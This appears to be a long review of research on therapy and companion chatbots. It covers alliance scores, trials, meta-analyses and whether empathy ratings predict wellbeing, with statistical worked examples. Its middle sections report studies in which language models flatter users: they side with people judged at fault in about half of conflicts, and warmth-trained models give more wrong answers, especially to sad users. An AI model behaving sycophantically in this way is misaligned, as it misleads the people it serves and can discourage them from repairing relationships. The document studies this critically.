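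Therabot also had some help from staff, who stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice.

### What an alliance score means for a chatbot

Most of these studies measure the alliance with versions of the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire for clients of human therapists. In the bond questions, clients rate whether they believe the therapist likes, respects and appreciates them. Researchers adapt the questionnaire by replacing the therapist with the chatbot, so users rate how far they agree that the chatbot likes them.

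Users rate their alliance with a chatbot surprisingly highly within days. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, asked 1,205 users of the mental health app Wysa to complete the inventory within five days of installing it. The average score was 3.64 for the overall alliance and 3.98 for the bond. The score was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered the second time, and the average may have risen only because the least impressed users had stopped answering.

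*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) responds to critics who thought that software without human empathy could not form a therapeutic bond. It compares bond scores from users of another app, Woebot, with published scores from face-to-face and group therapy. All five authors worked for Woebot's maker, and the Wysa study also had authors from Wysa's maker. A more basic problem is that the two sets of scores came from different people judging different kinds of helper.

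Suppose a woman rates her therapist 4 out of 5 after three months because he remembers her brother's name and once challenged her about her drinking. She might give an app the same rating after three days because it is kinder than she expected, but she would not miss the two equally or take the same advice from them. Liu and colleagues similarly proposed that people who saw little empathy in a chatbot still enjoyed talking to it because they had expected less.

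The scores also differ little between very different chatbots. Therabot's overall score of 3.59 is only slightly higher than the 3.43 that cancer patients gave an app with a scripted chatbot. If the scale measured how well a chatbot understands someone, we would expect a larger difference between a system that can respond to anything a person writes and one that can't. The two groups of users were different, so this isn't proof, but a chatbot can clearly get a high score without much capacity to understand.

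### Bond, tasks and goals

Lumy is the scripted chatbot that coaches users of CanRelax, a relaxation app for people with cancer. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) used Lumy to test which part of the alliance predicts recovery in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*. Lumy led weekly coaching sessions, and its designers wrote it to express empathy, celebrate achievements and use personal details such as nicknames. Users chose their own relaxation and mindfulness exercises and set a goal every two weeks for how many to do.

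The analysis covers 117 people, most of them women. They rated the alliance in week 4 and their distress in week 10. The distress scale runs from 0 to 45 and combines questions about depression and anxiety. Measuring the alliance first is better than measuring both at the end. The researchers calculated partial correlations, which estimate how two scores are related among people with the same initial distress, sex, age and expectations of the app. A negative value means that a stronger alliance went with less distress.

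| Part of the alliance | Average rating (1 to 5) | Partial correlation with later distress (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bond with Lumy | 4.04 | −0.10 (−0.27 to 0.09) |
| Agreement on goals | 3.46 | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) |
| Agreement on tasks | 2.79 | −0.20 (−0.37 to −0.01) |
| Whole alliance | 3.43 | −0.18 (−0.35 to 0.00) |

People liked Lumy best and were least convinced by the exercises, but their opinion of the exercises correlated most strongly with how they felt six weeks later, and their liking for Lumy correlated least. Schläpfer and colleagues cite several studies of other digital treatments with the same pattern. A developer who chose between two versions of the app by the bond score might therefore improve the part that matters least to how users later feel.

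One possible reason is a ceiling effect, since at least a quarter of the participants gave the bond the highest possible rating, 5. Some of them may have felt mildly fond of Lumy and others may have depended on it through months of chemotherapy, but they all gave the same rating, so the correlation can't reflect any difference in recovery between them. The ceiling probably explains only part of the result, because the bond ratings were still more spread out than the other two (an SD of 0.95, compared with about 0.75). That left plenty of variation that could have been correlated with distress.

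A simpler possibility is that the three correlations don't really differ. The intervals for tasks and goals just exclude zero and the one for the bond includes it, but all three overlap almost completely. To compare two correlations, we need the uncertainty of the difference between them. This depends on how closely the two ratings go together, because the same people gave both. If bond and task ratings have a correlation of 0.6, which is an assumption but a plausible one for parts of the same questionnaire, the margin of error for the difference is about

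1.96 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 112) ≈ 0.17

where 112 is roughly the number of participants after allowing for the adjustments. The difference between the bond and task correlations is 0.10, so its interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.27. A trial of this size can't tell us that tasks matter more than the bond. The similar results elsewhere are a better reason to believe it.

All the correlations are also small. Squaring −0.18 gives 0.03, so differences in the alliance correspond to about 3% of the variation in later distress. Schläpfer and colleagues estimate about 5%. Someone whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger was later about one point less distressed on the 45-point scale.

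### When the improvement comes first

Suppose a patient starts sleeping better in week 2 because her chemotherapy has ended. In week 4 she likes the app, agrees that its exercises suit her, and gives Lumy the highest alliance score. In week 10 she is still sleeping well and reports little distress. Her alliance score correctly predicted her later distress score, but the alliance did not contribute to her recovery.

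Schläpfer and colleagues say the bond may be a consequence of early improvement. That explanation applies at least as well to the task score. The inventory's task questions cover whether the work gives people new ways of looking at their problem and whether they believe it will help them change. Someone who is already improving has good reason to say yes, so part of the task score comes close to measuring progress already made.

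A small calculation shows how large a misleading correlation could be. Suppose the alliance has no effect at all, and people who improve in the first four weeks both rate it higher (a correlation of 0.4) and have less distress at week 10 (−0.5). The correlation between the alliance and later distress is then

0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20

which is as large as any of the correlations for the full CanRelax sample. The two starting figures are invented, but neither is extreme. As with loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial, adjusting for scores at the start does not remove the problem. The researchers would have to adjust for distress in week 4, when people rated the alliance.

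The same mechanism could inflate the coefficient of −0.58 in the student trial. If students rated the alliance after most of their improvement, much of that figure may reflect gratitude. Measuring the bond and symptoms frequently would help, since a bond that causes recovery should grow before symptoms fall. Evidence on timing is still scarce. Schläpfer's team noted in March 2026 that recent research on AI agents had collected alliance ratings without testing whether they predicted outcomes.

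Kirk and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by randomising the chatbot's warmth. The warmer models made people feel more understood but no less depressed or anxious. Those models offered no treatment, however, so warmth could matter more when it helps a depressed person persist with exercises that work.

### Whether more use means more recovery

The most plausible way for a bond to help is that a person who likes a chatbot opens it more often, does more of the exercises and so gets better. The link between bond and use has some support, since students with a stronger alliance in Shoshani's trial used the chatbot more. It is less certain that more use leads to recovery.

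In a six-week trial, researchers assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to either the app Limbic Care or a PDF workbook. Both taught the same cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) content, in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. The app's chatbot also tailors the exercises to each person's problem and gives sympathetic replies when people simply want to talk. People can't bond with a workbook as they might with a chatbot, so the trial comes close to comparing CBT with and without a sympathetic companion.

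People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but the two groups' symptoms improved by a similar amount on average. App users may have spent some of that time on pleasant conversation, and doing one workbook exercise properly may help as much as chatting about it for a week. The study had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in either group would have happened anyway.

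The researchers found that anxiety fell more among people who used the app's personalised features than among those who used the workbook. This is encouraging for tailored treatment, but the people who used the features had chosen to do so. Luettgau and colleagues' finding that people who followed GPT-4o's advice felt better has the same weakness, and it was equally true of advice about hobbies.

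A second trial compared a therapy chatbot with an ordinary chatbot rather than a workbook. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small next step instead of analysing the problem at length. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third had no treatment.

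PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 0.47 SD with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT, compared with no treatment. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression scale. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. People were more likely to finish all nine ChatGPT conversations (62%) than all nine therapy sessions (39%).

The two chatbots may have done equally well because both responded patiently and sympathetically. Different schools of human therapy also tend to produce similar results. But the researchers also asked both groups to talk about their problems three times a week, and both knew they were getting something that might help, while the comparison group got nothing. Kuta and colleagues could have separated these explanations by adding a fourth group that had the same nine conversations with a deliberately emotionally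 distant chatbot.

The trial was a pilot and far too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(1/44 + 1/60) ≈ 0.39 SD

so either chatbot could be better by an amount that patients would notice.

### What the pooled trials add

In *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (2026), Sohn, Ha and colleagues pooled trials of therapy chatbots published up to October 2025. Compared with control groups of all kinds, chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 SD (interval 0.17 to 0.46) in 38 trials and anxiety by 0.28 SD (0.05 to 0.51) in 34. The effect on depression means that about 62% of people with a chatbot end up less depressed than the average person in the control group. This benefit was larger among people who already had symptoms when they started.

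Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, reviewed only trials of CBT in adults with symptoms, ten in all with 1,301 people. They found a somewhat larger effect on depression, 0.40 SD (0.17 to 0.62), but practically none on anxiety, 0.03 SD (−0.09 to 0.15). The two anxiety results are compatible, since a true benefit of about 0.1 SD would lie inside both intervals. Shoshani's much larger effect on anxiety is therefore unusual, and other teams will need to replicate it before anyone relies on it.

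Most of the evidence comes from chatbots that choose their replies from a prepared set, which were used in 31 of the 39 trials in Sohn's review and eight of the ten in Yuan's. These chatbots can offer sympathy, as Lumy does, but they can't write the detailed, personal replies that get current models such high empathy scores. They still reduced depression, so a chatbot can help without being able to write such replies. That ability might still add something, but there have been too few trials of generative chatbots to tell how much.

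The benefit may also be short-lived. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, gave 140 adults in Hong Kong ten scripted sessions over ten days, while 145 others waited. Depression was 0.26 SD lower in the chatbot group immediately afterwards, but the groups no longer differed significantly at follow-up. Tong and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials, in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety after eight weeks, but neither effect remained at three months.

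## Why a well-rated reply may fail to help later

In several of the trials so far, people felt understood by a chatbot and still ended up no less lonely or depressed than a comparison group. There are at least four possible explanations. A reply may comfort people without changing how they see the problem. It may take their side in a conflict they would do better to mend. A chatbot can't give them the experience of being needed. Or the conversations may take up time they would otherwise spend with other people. (Habituation alone is not enough, because Kirk and colleagues' participants still felt much better understood by the warm models in the last week.)

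Suppose a woman and her sister have stopped speaking after a quarrel over who should look after their mother. Every evening for a month, the woman writes to a chatbot about it. The replies are kind, and she would rate most of them nine out of ten. Each explanation predicts something different about her at the end of the month, though more than one could be true of her.

### Comfort without a change of view

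The psychologist Bernard Rimé argues that a bad experience keeps hurting for as long as the person judges it in the same way. Retelling it brings back the same judgement and so the same emotion. A sympathetic listener soothes the distress, but it returns once the conversation is over. To recover, the person has to see the event differently, and a listener can help by reframing it.

On this account, the woman feels better every evening, but mention of her sister's name upsets her as much in week four as in week one. She might have recovered if the chatbot had prompted her to consider that her sister was frightened rather than selfish. The account predicts that, of two equally warm chatbots used equally often, the one that also helps users see their situation differently will do more good.

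Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this with human listeners. Each of 89 psychology students brought a friend, partner or sibling, who watched a distressing nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. The two then talked about it for five to ten minutes. The researchers had secretly told some students to show empathy and sympathy and others to stay emotionally neutral. They also told half of each group to reframe the film, for instance by saying that such footage had led to stricter laws and that people are capable of great kindness too. Two days later, 81 of the viewers came back and watched the film again.

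| What the listener did | Upset by the film after the talk (1 to 10) | Upset two days later | Loneliness after the talk (20 to 100) | Loneliness two days later | How much the talk had helped, rated two days later (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforted and reframed | 6.50 | 6.09 | 29.78 | 31.10 | 4.62 |
| Only comforted | 7.55 | 7.15 | 31.45 | 32.05 | 4.47 |
| Only reframed | 5.82 | 5.30 | 35.05 | 35.05 | 4.23 |
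| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 35.13 | 34.85 | 3.70 |

Viewers whose listener had reframed the film were less upset by it, both straight after the talk and two days later, when the difference was about 0.6 SD. Comfort made people slightly more upset at first and had no significant effect at the second viewing. Yet comforted viewers tended to rate the talk as more helpful (4.51 compared with 3.96, a difference just short of statistical significance), while reframing made no significant difference to that rating.

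The loneliness results are less clear than the paper suggests. Comforted viewers were less lonely just after the talk. Two days later, the gap had only shrunk from 4.5 points to 3.4, but a 3.4-point gap is not statistically significant with 81 people, and Nils and Rimé conclude that the benefit had vanished. The neutral listeners may also have caused the gap, since a close friend who suddenly shows no sympathy could make someone feel lonely.

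A film also differs from a family quarrel. The reframing listeners had good news to pass on, such as the trial of Nazis at Nuremberg, but nobody can promise the woman that her sister will come round. Still, a similar 2004 experiment by Lepore and three colleagues, which Nils and Rimé describe, provides some independent support. Some people discussed a film with a listener who questioned their view of it, and others with a listener who agreed with them. Only those whose view was questioned recovered better than people who had not talked at all.

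*The dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation* (2025) found that people who wanted a certain kind of support tended to receive it. The paper suggests that this is why they find talking helpful even when they don't recover. This may explain why people keep seeking comfort even if it does little for them. A chatbot that adapts to each message could be especially good at giving people the support they want.

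Whether this explains the results with AI depends partly on what chatbots write. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues had two model judges examine 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The judges looked for three kinds of reframing, such as an alternative interpretation of events, and found each in 68% to 85% of the replies. So current models do more than comfort people. But readers can fail to take in a new perspective that a reply offers. Even with a chatbot built to help people reframe stress, one participant in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) reported "Lots of validation" and would have liked more of a challenge.

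*A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) reports that people felt better after each session with a robot that prompted them to reinterpret bad experiences, and that they came to handle their emotions more constructively over regular sessions at a university. To know whether reinterpreting the experiences caused these improvements, researchers would need to compare this robot with one that only comforts people.

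Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a comparison in a three-week trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to no AI or to one of three versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with the user, one that stayed neutral and presented several perspectives, and one that looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. If they had mainly lacked a new perspective, the neutral and challenging versions should have left them feeling better than the agreeable one, but emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three. This is evidence against the theory, but it is not decisive, because several perspectives may not include a consoling one, and an AI that looks for flaws in someone's reasoning may not console them at all.

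### Taking the user's side

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The reply "I can see why that hurt" accepts her feelings, while "She had no right to say that" also accepts her accusation. Because the chatbot has only her account, it can easily slip from the first kind of reply to the second. If it does so every evening, she may grow surer that she is right and less inclined to ring her sister. After a month, the quarrel may be harder to resolve, and she may be lonelier without her sister's company. If this explanation is right, such replies should do harm in conflicts with other people, especially when the user is partly at fault, but little harm to someone worried about a medical test.

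Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often models take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 questions and statements. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer behaved badly in all 2,000 posts, but the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of them on average.

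The team then ran three pre-registered experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real past conflict with an AI for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
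|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. The effect on willingness to repair a conflict was much smaller when the conflict was their own, but still clear (95% interval −0.75 to −0.22). In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

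The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. An AI that tells people they behaved badly will probably make them feel less in the right, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say people often read the replies they tried to make neutral as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. So it is still uncertain how much harm agreement does compared with an even-handed reply.

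Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions within minutes of the reply. They did not check a month later whether participants had made up with the other person, or whether those who had not were lonelier. A reply that discourages an apology can be good advice if the other person has behaved badly and will do so again.

Warmth and agreement are separate things, and in the first of the three experiments a warm tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But training a model to be warmer can also make it more agreeable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models on them. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers, about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy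 theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four sets of questions in their original form.)

The training itself did not cause the decline, because three of the models received the same training with replies rewritten in a cold style and did about as well as before or better. But the researchers deliberately included validating language in the warm style, so some of the extra agreement may come from how they defined warmth. A family quarrel also has no checkable answer. Still, the study shows that warmth can make a model less likely to contradict people, especially sad ones, and the woman may need to be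 contradicted. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector, which made models friendlier, also made them more sycophantic.

An outside rater might not notice when a reply takes the user's side. Chi and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to reply either as a close friend or as a therapist. The friend agreed more with the user's version of events and reframed less than the therapist did. Yet 94 American adults rated the two as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). In 30 cases, two clinically trained annotators had both found a particular kind of endorsement in a reply, but a majority of the lay raters spotted it in only 18 of them. The annotators also often disagreed with each other about endorsement, so even trained people find it hard to tell sympathy from taking sides.

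Users like agreement for much the same reason they rate a reply as empathetic, which is that they feel understood. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of GPT-4o without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

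### Being needed

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial in which students texted either a chatbot or each other, suspects that people also need to give support. With a chatbot, she told UBC, "you never have the chance to give something back". In her view, supporting another person makes people feel that they matter, and this may be what relieves loneliness.

If the woman complained to a friend every evening instead, the friend would eventually have a bad week too, and the woman would have to listen. The chatbot never has a bad week, so after a month nobody has relied on her, though she may have had excellent advice about her sister and even followed it. If this explanation is right, better replies will not help, however well they reframe the problem. Someone who spends the month supporting a stranger, however, will become less lonely, even if the stranger offers little sympathy in return.

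Research on human relationships gives this some support. Stephanie Brown and three colleagues reported in 2003 that older married people who gave more practical help to friends and relatives, or more emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die over the next five years. Once the researchers took giving into account, receiving support made no difference. But healthier people can give more help, and it is hard to adjust for health completely. Survival is also a very different outcome from loneliness.

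The evidence from AI trials is limited. Students in Li's trial expressed more empathy to each other than to the chatbot, but the human and chatbot partners also differed in other ways.

Other results suggest that people can feel less lonely without giving anything back, at least briefly. The comforted viewers in Nils and Rimé's experiment felt less lonely, although they were talking to people they already cared for, and so did people who spent 15 minutes with De Freitas and colleagues' caring chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' warm models talked about their own supposed feelings, which gave users something to respond to. But the users' social health hardly changed, perhaps because they knew the models didn't need them. A better test would pair strangers and assign one of each pair to do most of the listening. If being needed is what matters, the listeners should benefit at least as much as the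 talkers.

### Time and attention taken from other people

According to displacement theory, what a chatbot writes matters much less than what people would otherwise have done with the time. Suppose a woman used to ring an old friend after dinner. Now she opens the chatbot, feels better, and sees no reason to ring. By the end of the month, the friend has stopped expecting her calls. A highly rated reply can make this worse, because it gives her a reason to come back to the chatbot. The theory predicts that an unfriendly but useful assistant would do as much harm if it took up the same evenings, and that a conversation at three in the morning, when her friend is asleep, would do no harm.

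The theory has a mixed record with earlier technologies. In 1998 Robert Kraut, who later worked on the panel study of Character.AI users, and his colleagues studied people in their first year or two on the internet. Those who used it more went on to talk less with their families and became lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up many of the same people, most of these effects had disappeared. A common objection to the theory is that time online may replace television rather than visits to friends, in which case the person loses little company.

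Several results with AI fit the displacement theory. The French participants who talked to an AI every day ate dinner alone more often, and Americans who took a two-week break from AI saw more of other people. Displacement also requires a lasting habit, and Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of one in their panel. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start had nearly twice the odds, per standard deviation of intensity, of still using them about a year later, and they also came to rely on chatbots more for companionship.

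In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used an agreeable AI spent as much time with others as people who used a neutral one. Both groups had 12 conversations with the AI, which took roughly the same amount of time. The comparison therefore shows that an agreeable AI displaces no more human contact than a neutral one, but not whether both displace some.

Those with the agreeable AI were, however, less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI (an SMD of 0.20). The agreeable AI's users also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands people immediately can raise the standard by which they judge their friends. The woman might still ring her friend, but get impatient when she has to explain who said what.

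In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the agreeable AI led participants to expect that making someone close to them understand the same problem would take more effort (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough (0.26 SD). Both effects are small, and the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, so other teams should repeat the trial before anyone relies on its results. If the result holds up, a chatbot could weaken friendships even when users spend as much time with their friends as before.

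### Too small a dose

The woman's conversations may do her good, but too little to show up on a questionnaire about her whole life. Ten minutes a day is a small part of anyone's life, and how lonely or depressed people are depends on their health, work, family and temperament, which a chatbot hardly affects.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale after each chat. Suppose the relief lasts two hours and the person is awake for 16. Averaged over the day, the benefit is

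5.9 × 2/16 ≈ 0.7 points

Assuming scores have an SD of 25 points, that is 0.03 SD, slightly less than the smallest effect the French trial could have detected with more than 12,000 people. The two hours are also an assumption. Nearly every trial in this field would fail to detect this relief, even though it would be real.

But other treatments of similar length, including texting with a stranger and some therapy chatbots, have changed the same kinds of score. A weak treatment also can't explain why the French participants became lonelier. A short treatment may be enough if it starts something that continues after it ends, such as a friendship or a new way of handling bad moods.

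If chatbots fail to help because people talk to them too little, an hour a day should help more than ten minutes. Displacement theory predicts the opposite, at least for people who would otherwise have company. A trial that randomly assigned people to different amounts of conversation could help decide between these explanations. It should also measure the problem that people bring to the chatbot. A woman who follows good advice and makes peace with her sister could still get the same score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, so researchers would learn more by asking whether the two are speaking again.

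## How much a rating can tell us about an outcome

The claim that empathy ratings predict wellbeing can mean three things, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that, among users of one chatbot, those who feel better understood end up better off. The second is that making a chatbot seem more understanding improves its users' lives. The third is that ranking chatbots by empathy gives much the same order as ranking them by their users' wellbeing.

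### Three meanings of "predicts"

To compare the users of a single chatbot, we can express each person's rating and later outcome as distances from the group average, in standard deviations (z_rating and z_outcome). The correlation is then

r = average of (z_rating × z_outcome)

A correlation coefficient is positive if people who give above-average ratings also tend to have above-average outcomes. In the CanRelax data of Schläpfer and colleagues, it was 0.18 for the whole alliance and 0.10 for the bond alone, while the student trial of a therapy chatbot gave a coefficient of 0.58. These figures can't show what would happen if the chatbot changed, because people who are recovering anyway may give higher ratings. They may also not apply to everyone. Among the 19 men in the CanRelax analysis, a stronger bond was associated with slightly more distress, but the sample was too small to establish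 even the direction of the relationship.

To learn whether a better-rated chatbot makes people better off, researchers have to assign users at random to two versions, A and B. The gain in outcome for each unit of rating is

(average outcome with A − average outcome with B) / (average rating of A − average rating of B)

Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cool models provides both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. So does De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of a caring and a formal assistant, although only for the first few minutes. Using the fraction means attributing the whole difference in outcome to the rating, which is valid only if the two versions don't differ in anything else that affects the outcome. Kirk's warm models were probably also more sycophantic, so even this trial doesn't isolate the effect of feeling understood.

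For a leaderboard, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are K chatbots, and d is the difference between a chatbot's rank by rating and its rank by outcome, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K × (K² − 1))

Suppose five chatbots rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by rating and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by outcome. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

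None of the trials so far can provide these numbers for a set of competing chatbots. Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of warmth in a single model. In the French trial, Fréget and colleagues let participants choose their own AI tool, so any difference between tools could be due to differences between the people who chose them.

Medical statisticians have long distinguished between two ways that a surrogate, a measure used in place of an outcome, can predict that outcome. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes separate measures for the two. One captures how well a patient's surrogate score predicts the same patient's outcome. The other treats each trial as a single data point and captures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises Britain's health service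 on what to pay for, does not accept the patient-level link alone as sufficient. By that standard, a correlation between empathy ratings and later wellbeing among users of one app is not enough to justify choosing between apps by their ratings.

### How large a trial would need to be

Suppose the link in the CanRelax data is causal. The expected benefit of a better-rated chatbot is then

gain in outcome = r × gain in rating

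AI replies in the pooled medical studies scored 0.87 SD higher for empathy than clinicians' replies. With a correlation of 0.18, that would improve the outcome by 0.18 × 0.87 ≈ 0.16 SD. The number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of reaching it to 80%. A difference of 0.16 SD needs roughly 640 people per group. With the bond's correlation of 0.10, the expected benefit is 0.087 SD, and each group needs roughly 2,070.

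These numbers combine figures that aren't directly comparable. The 0.87 comes from outside readers' ratings of single replies, and the 0.18 from people who had used a scripted chatbot for four weeks, so one SD on the first scale may not correspond to one SD on the second. The correlation is also uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.35. If it is 0.35, about 170 people per group would be enough to detect an effect, but if it is 0, there would be no effect to detect.

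The calculation is still a useful guide to scale. The student texting trial had about 100 people per group, and the trial that compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT had 44 and 60. Trials of that size can detect a large benefit but would usually miss one of 0.16 SD, so a finding of no significant difference in any of them is only weak evidence that ratings don't matter.

### Applying this to the warm and cool models

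Kirk and colleagues' trial was much larger. Its warm models led the cool ones by 10.34 points on feeling understood. The paper gives no SD for this rating, but we can estimate one from another comparison. People who discussed personal matters felt better understood than those who discussed policy, by 3.52 points (95% interval 1.24 to 5.81). There were 997 people in one group and 999 in the other, and half the width of the interval is 2.29 points, so

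SD ≈ 2.29 / (1.96 × √(1/997 + 1/999)) ≈ 26 points

The warm models therefore led by about 10.34 / 26 ≈ 0.40 SD. If the CanRelax correlation of 0.18 were causal and applied here, emotional health should have improved by 0.18 × 0.40 ≈ 0.07 SD. Kirk and colleagues report an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which seems to rule out an improvement that large. A correlation of 0.10 would imply 0.04 SD, which is inside the interval.

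However, the first of these comparisons is unfair to the rating. The CanRelax correlation describes differences among people who began equally distressed. Most people's emotional health changes little in a month, and such people differ much less from one another than the whole sample does. We can estimate by how much in Kirk's trial. About 728 people finished on each side of the comparison, and half the width of the interval is 0.05 SD, so the remaining spread is about

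0.05 / (1.96 × √(2/728)) ≈ 0.49 SD

The expected benefit falls to 0.18 × 0.40 × 0.49 ≈ 0.035 SD, which is comfortably inside the interval. So the trial doesn't rule out a causal link as weak as the one in the CanRelax data. (The sample sizes in the previous calculation depend on the same point. They hold only if the new trial also adjusts for people's scores at the start. Without that adjustment, it would need more people.)

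The trial is evidence against a strong link. The coefficient of 0.58 from the student trial would imply a benefit of about 0.11 SD, more than twice the upper end of the interval. The largest coefficient consistent with the interval is about 0.05 / (0.40 × 0.49) ≈ 0.26. That limit applies to general-purpose conversation, and feeling understood might matter more in treatment. The interval for social health reaches 0.10 SD, so the link with social health could be stronger.

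A benefit of 0.035 SD (about a sixth of a point on the PHQ-9, if its SD is 5) would hardly matter to any one user.

### When a better rating goes with a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make people worse off, even when the surrogate is correlated with better outcomes. So a weak link between rated empathy and later wellbeing doesn't guarantee that raising the ratings will bring even a small benefit.

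In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As Weir and Taylor explain, he required that a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it changes the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns this into four conditions that researchers can check:

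- The treatment improves the outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
- The treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer significant once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate.

The last condition is the most demanding, because the treatment's entire effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. A chatbot's whole effect on loneliness would have to come from whether users feel understood. If the chatbot also takes up evenings that people would have spent with friends, the rating can't capture that part of its effect.

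The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that an effect can stop being significant after an adjustment simply because the trial is small. The criteria also require an effect on the outcome. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect for warmth, so their comparison can't validate the rating, however closely the two scores are correlated.

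In a hypothetical test, a company gives 100 people a warmer version of its chatbot and keeps another 100 on the original. It measures wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Original version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who feel heard | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average wellbeing of users who feel heard | 60 | 54 |
| Average wellbeing of the other users | 50 | 44 |
| Average wellbeing of all users | 54 | 52 |

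In both versions, users who feel heard score 10 points higher than those who don't. The warmer version doubles the number who feel heard. Yet its users are worse off on average:

original: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54

warmer: 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 44 = 52

If feeling heard raises a person's wellbeing by 10 points, and the warmer version makes 40 more people in 100 feel heard, average wellbeing rises by 4 points. But the warmer version also keeps people at home in the evenings, which lowers every user's wellbeing by 6 points, so the average falls by 2 overall. If the 10-point gap exists only because cheerful people are quicker to feel heard, then feeling heard adds nothing, and the average falls by the full 6 points.

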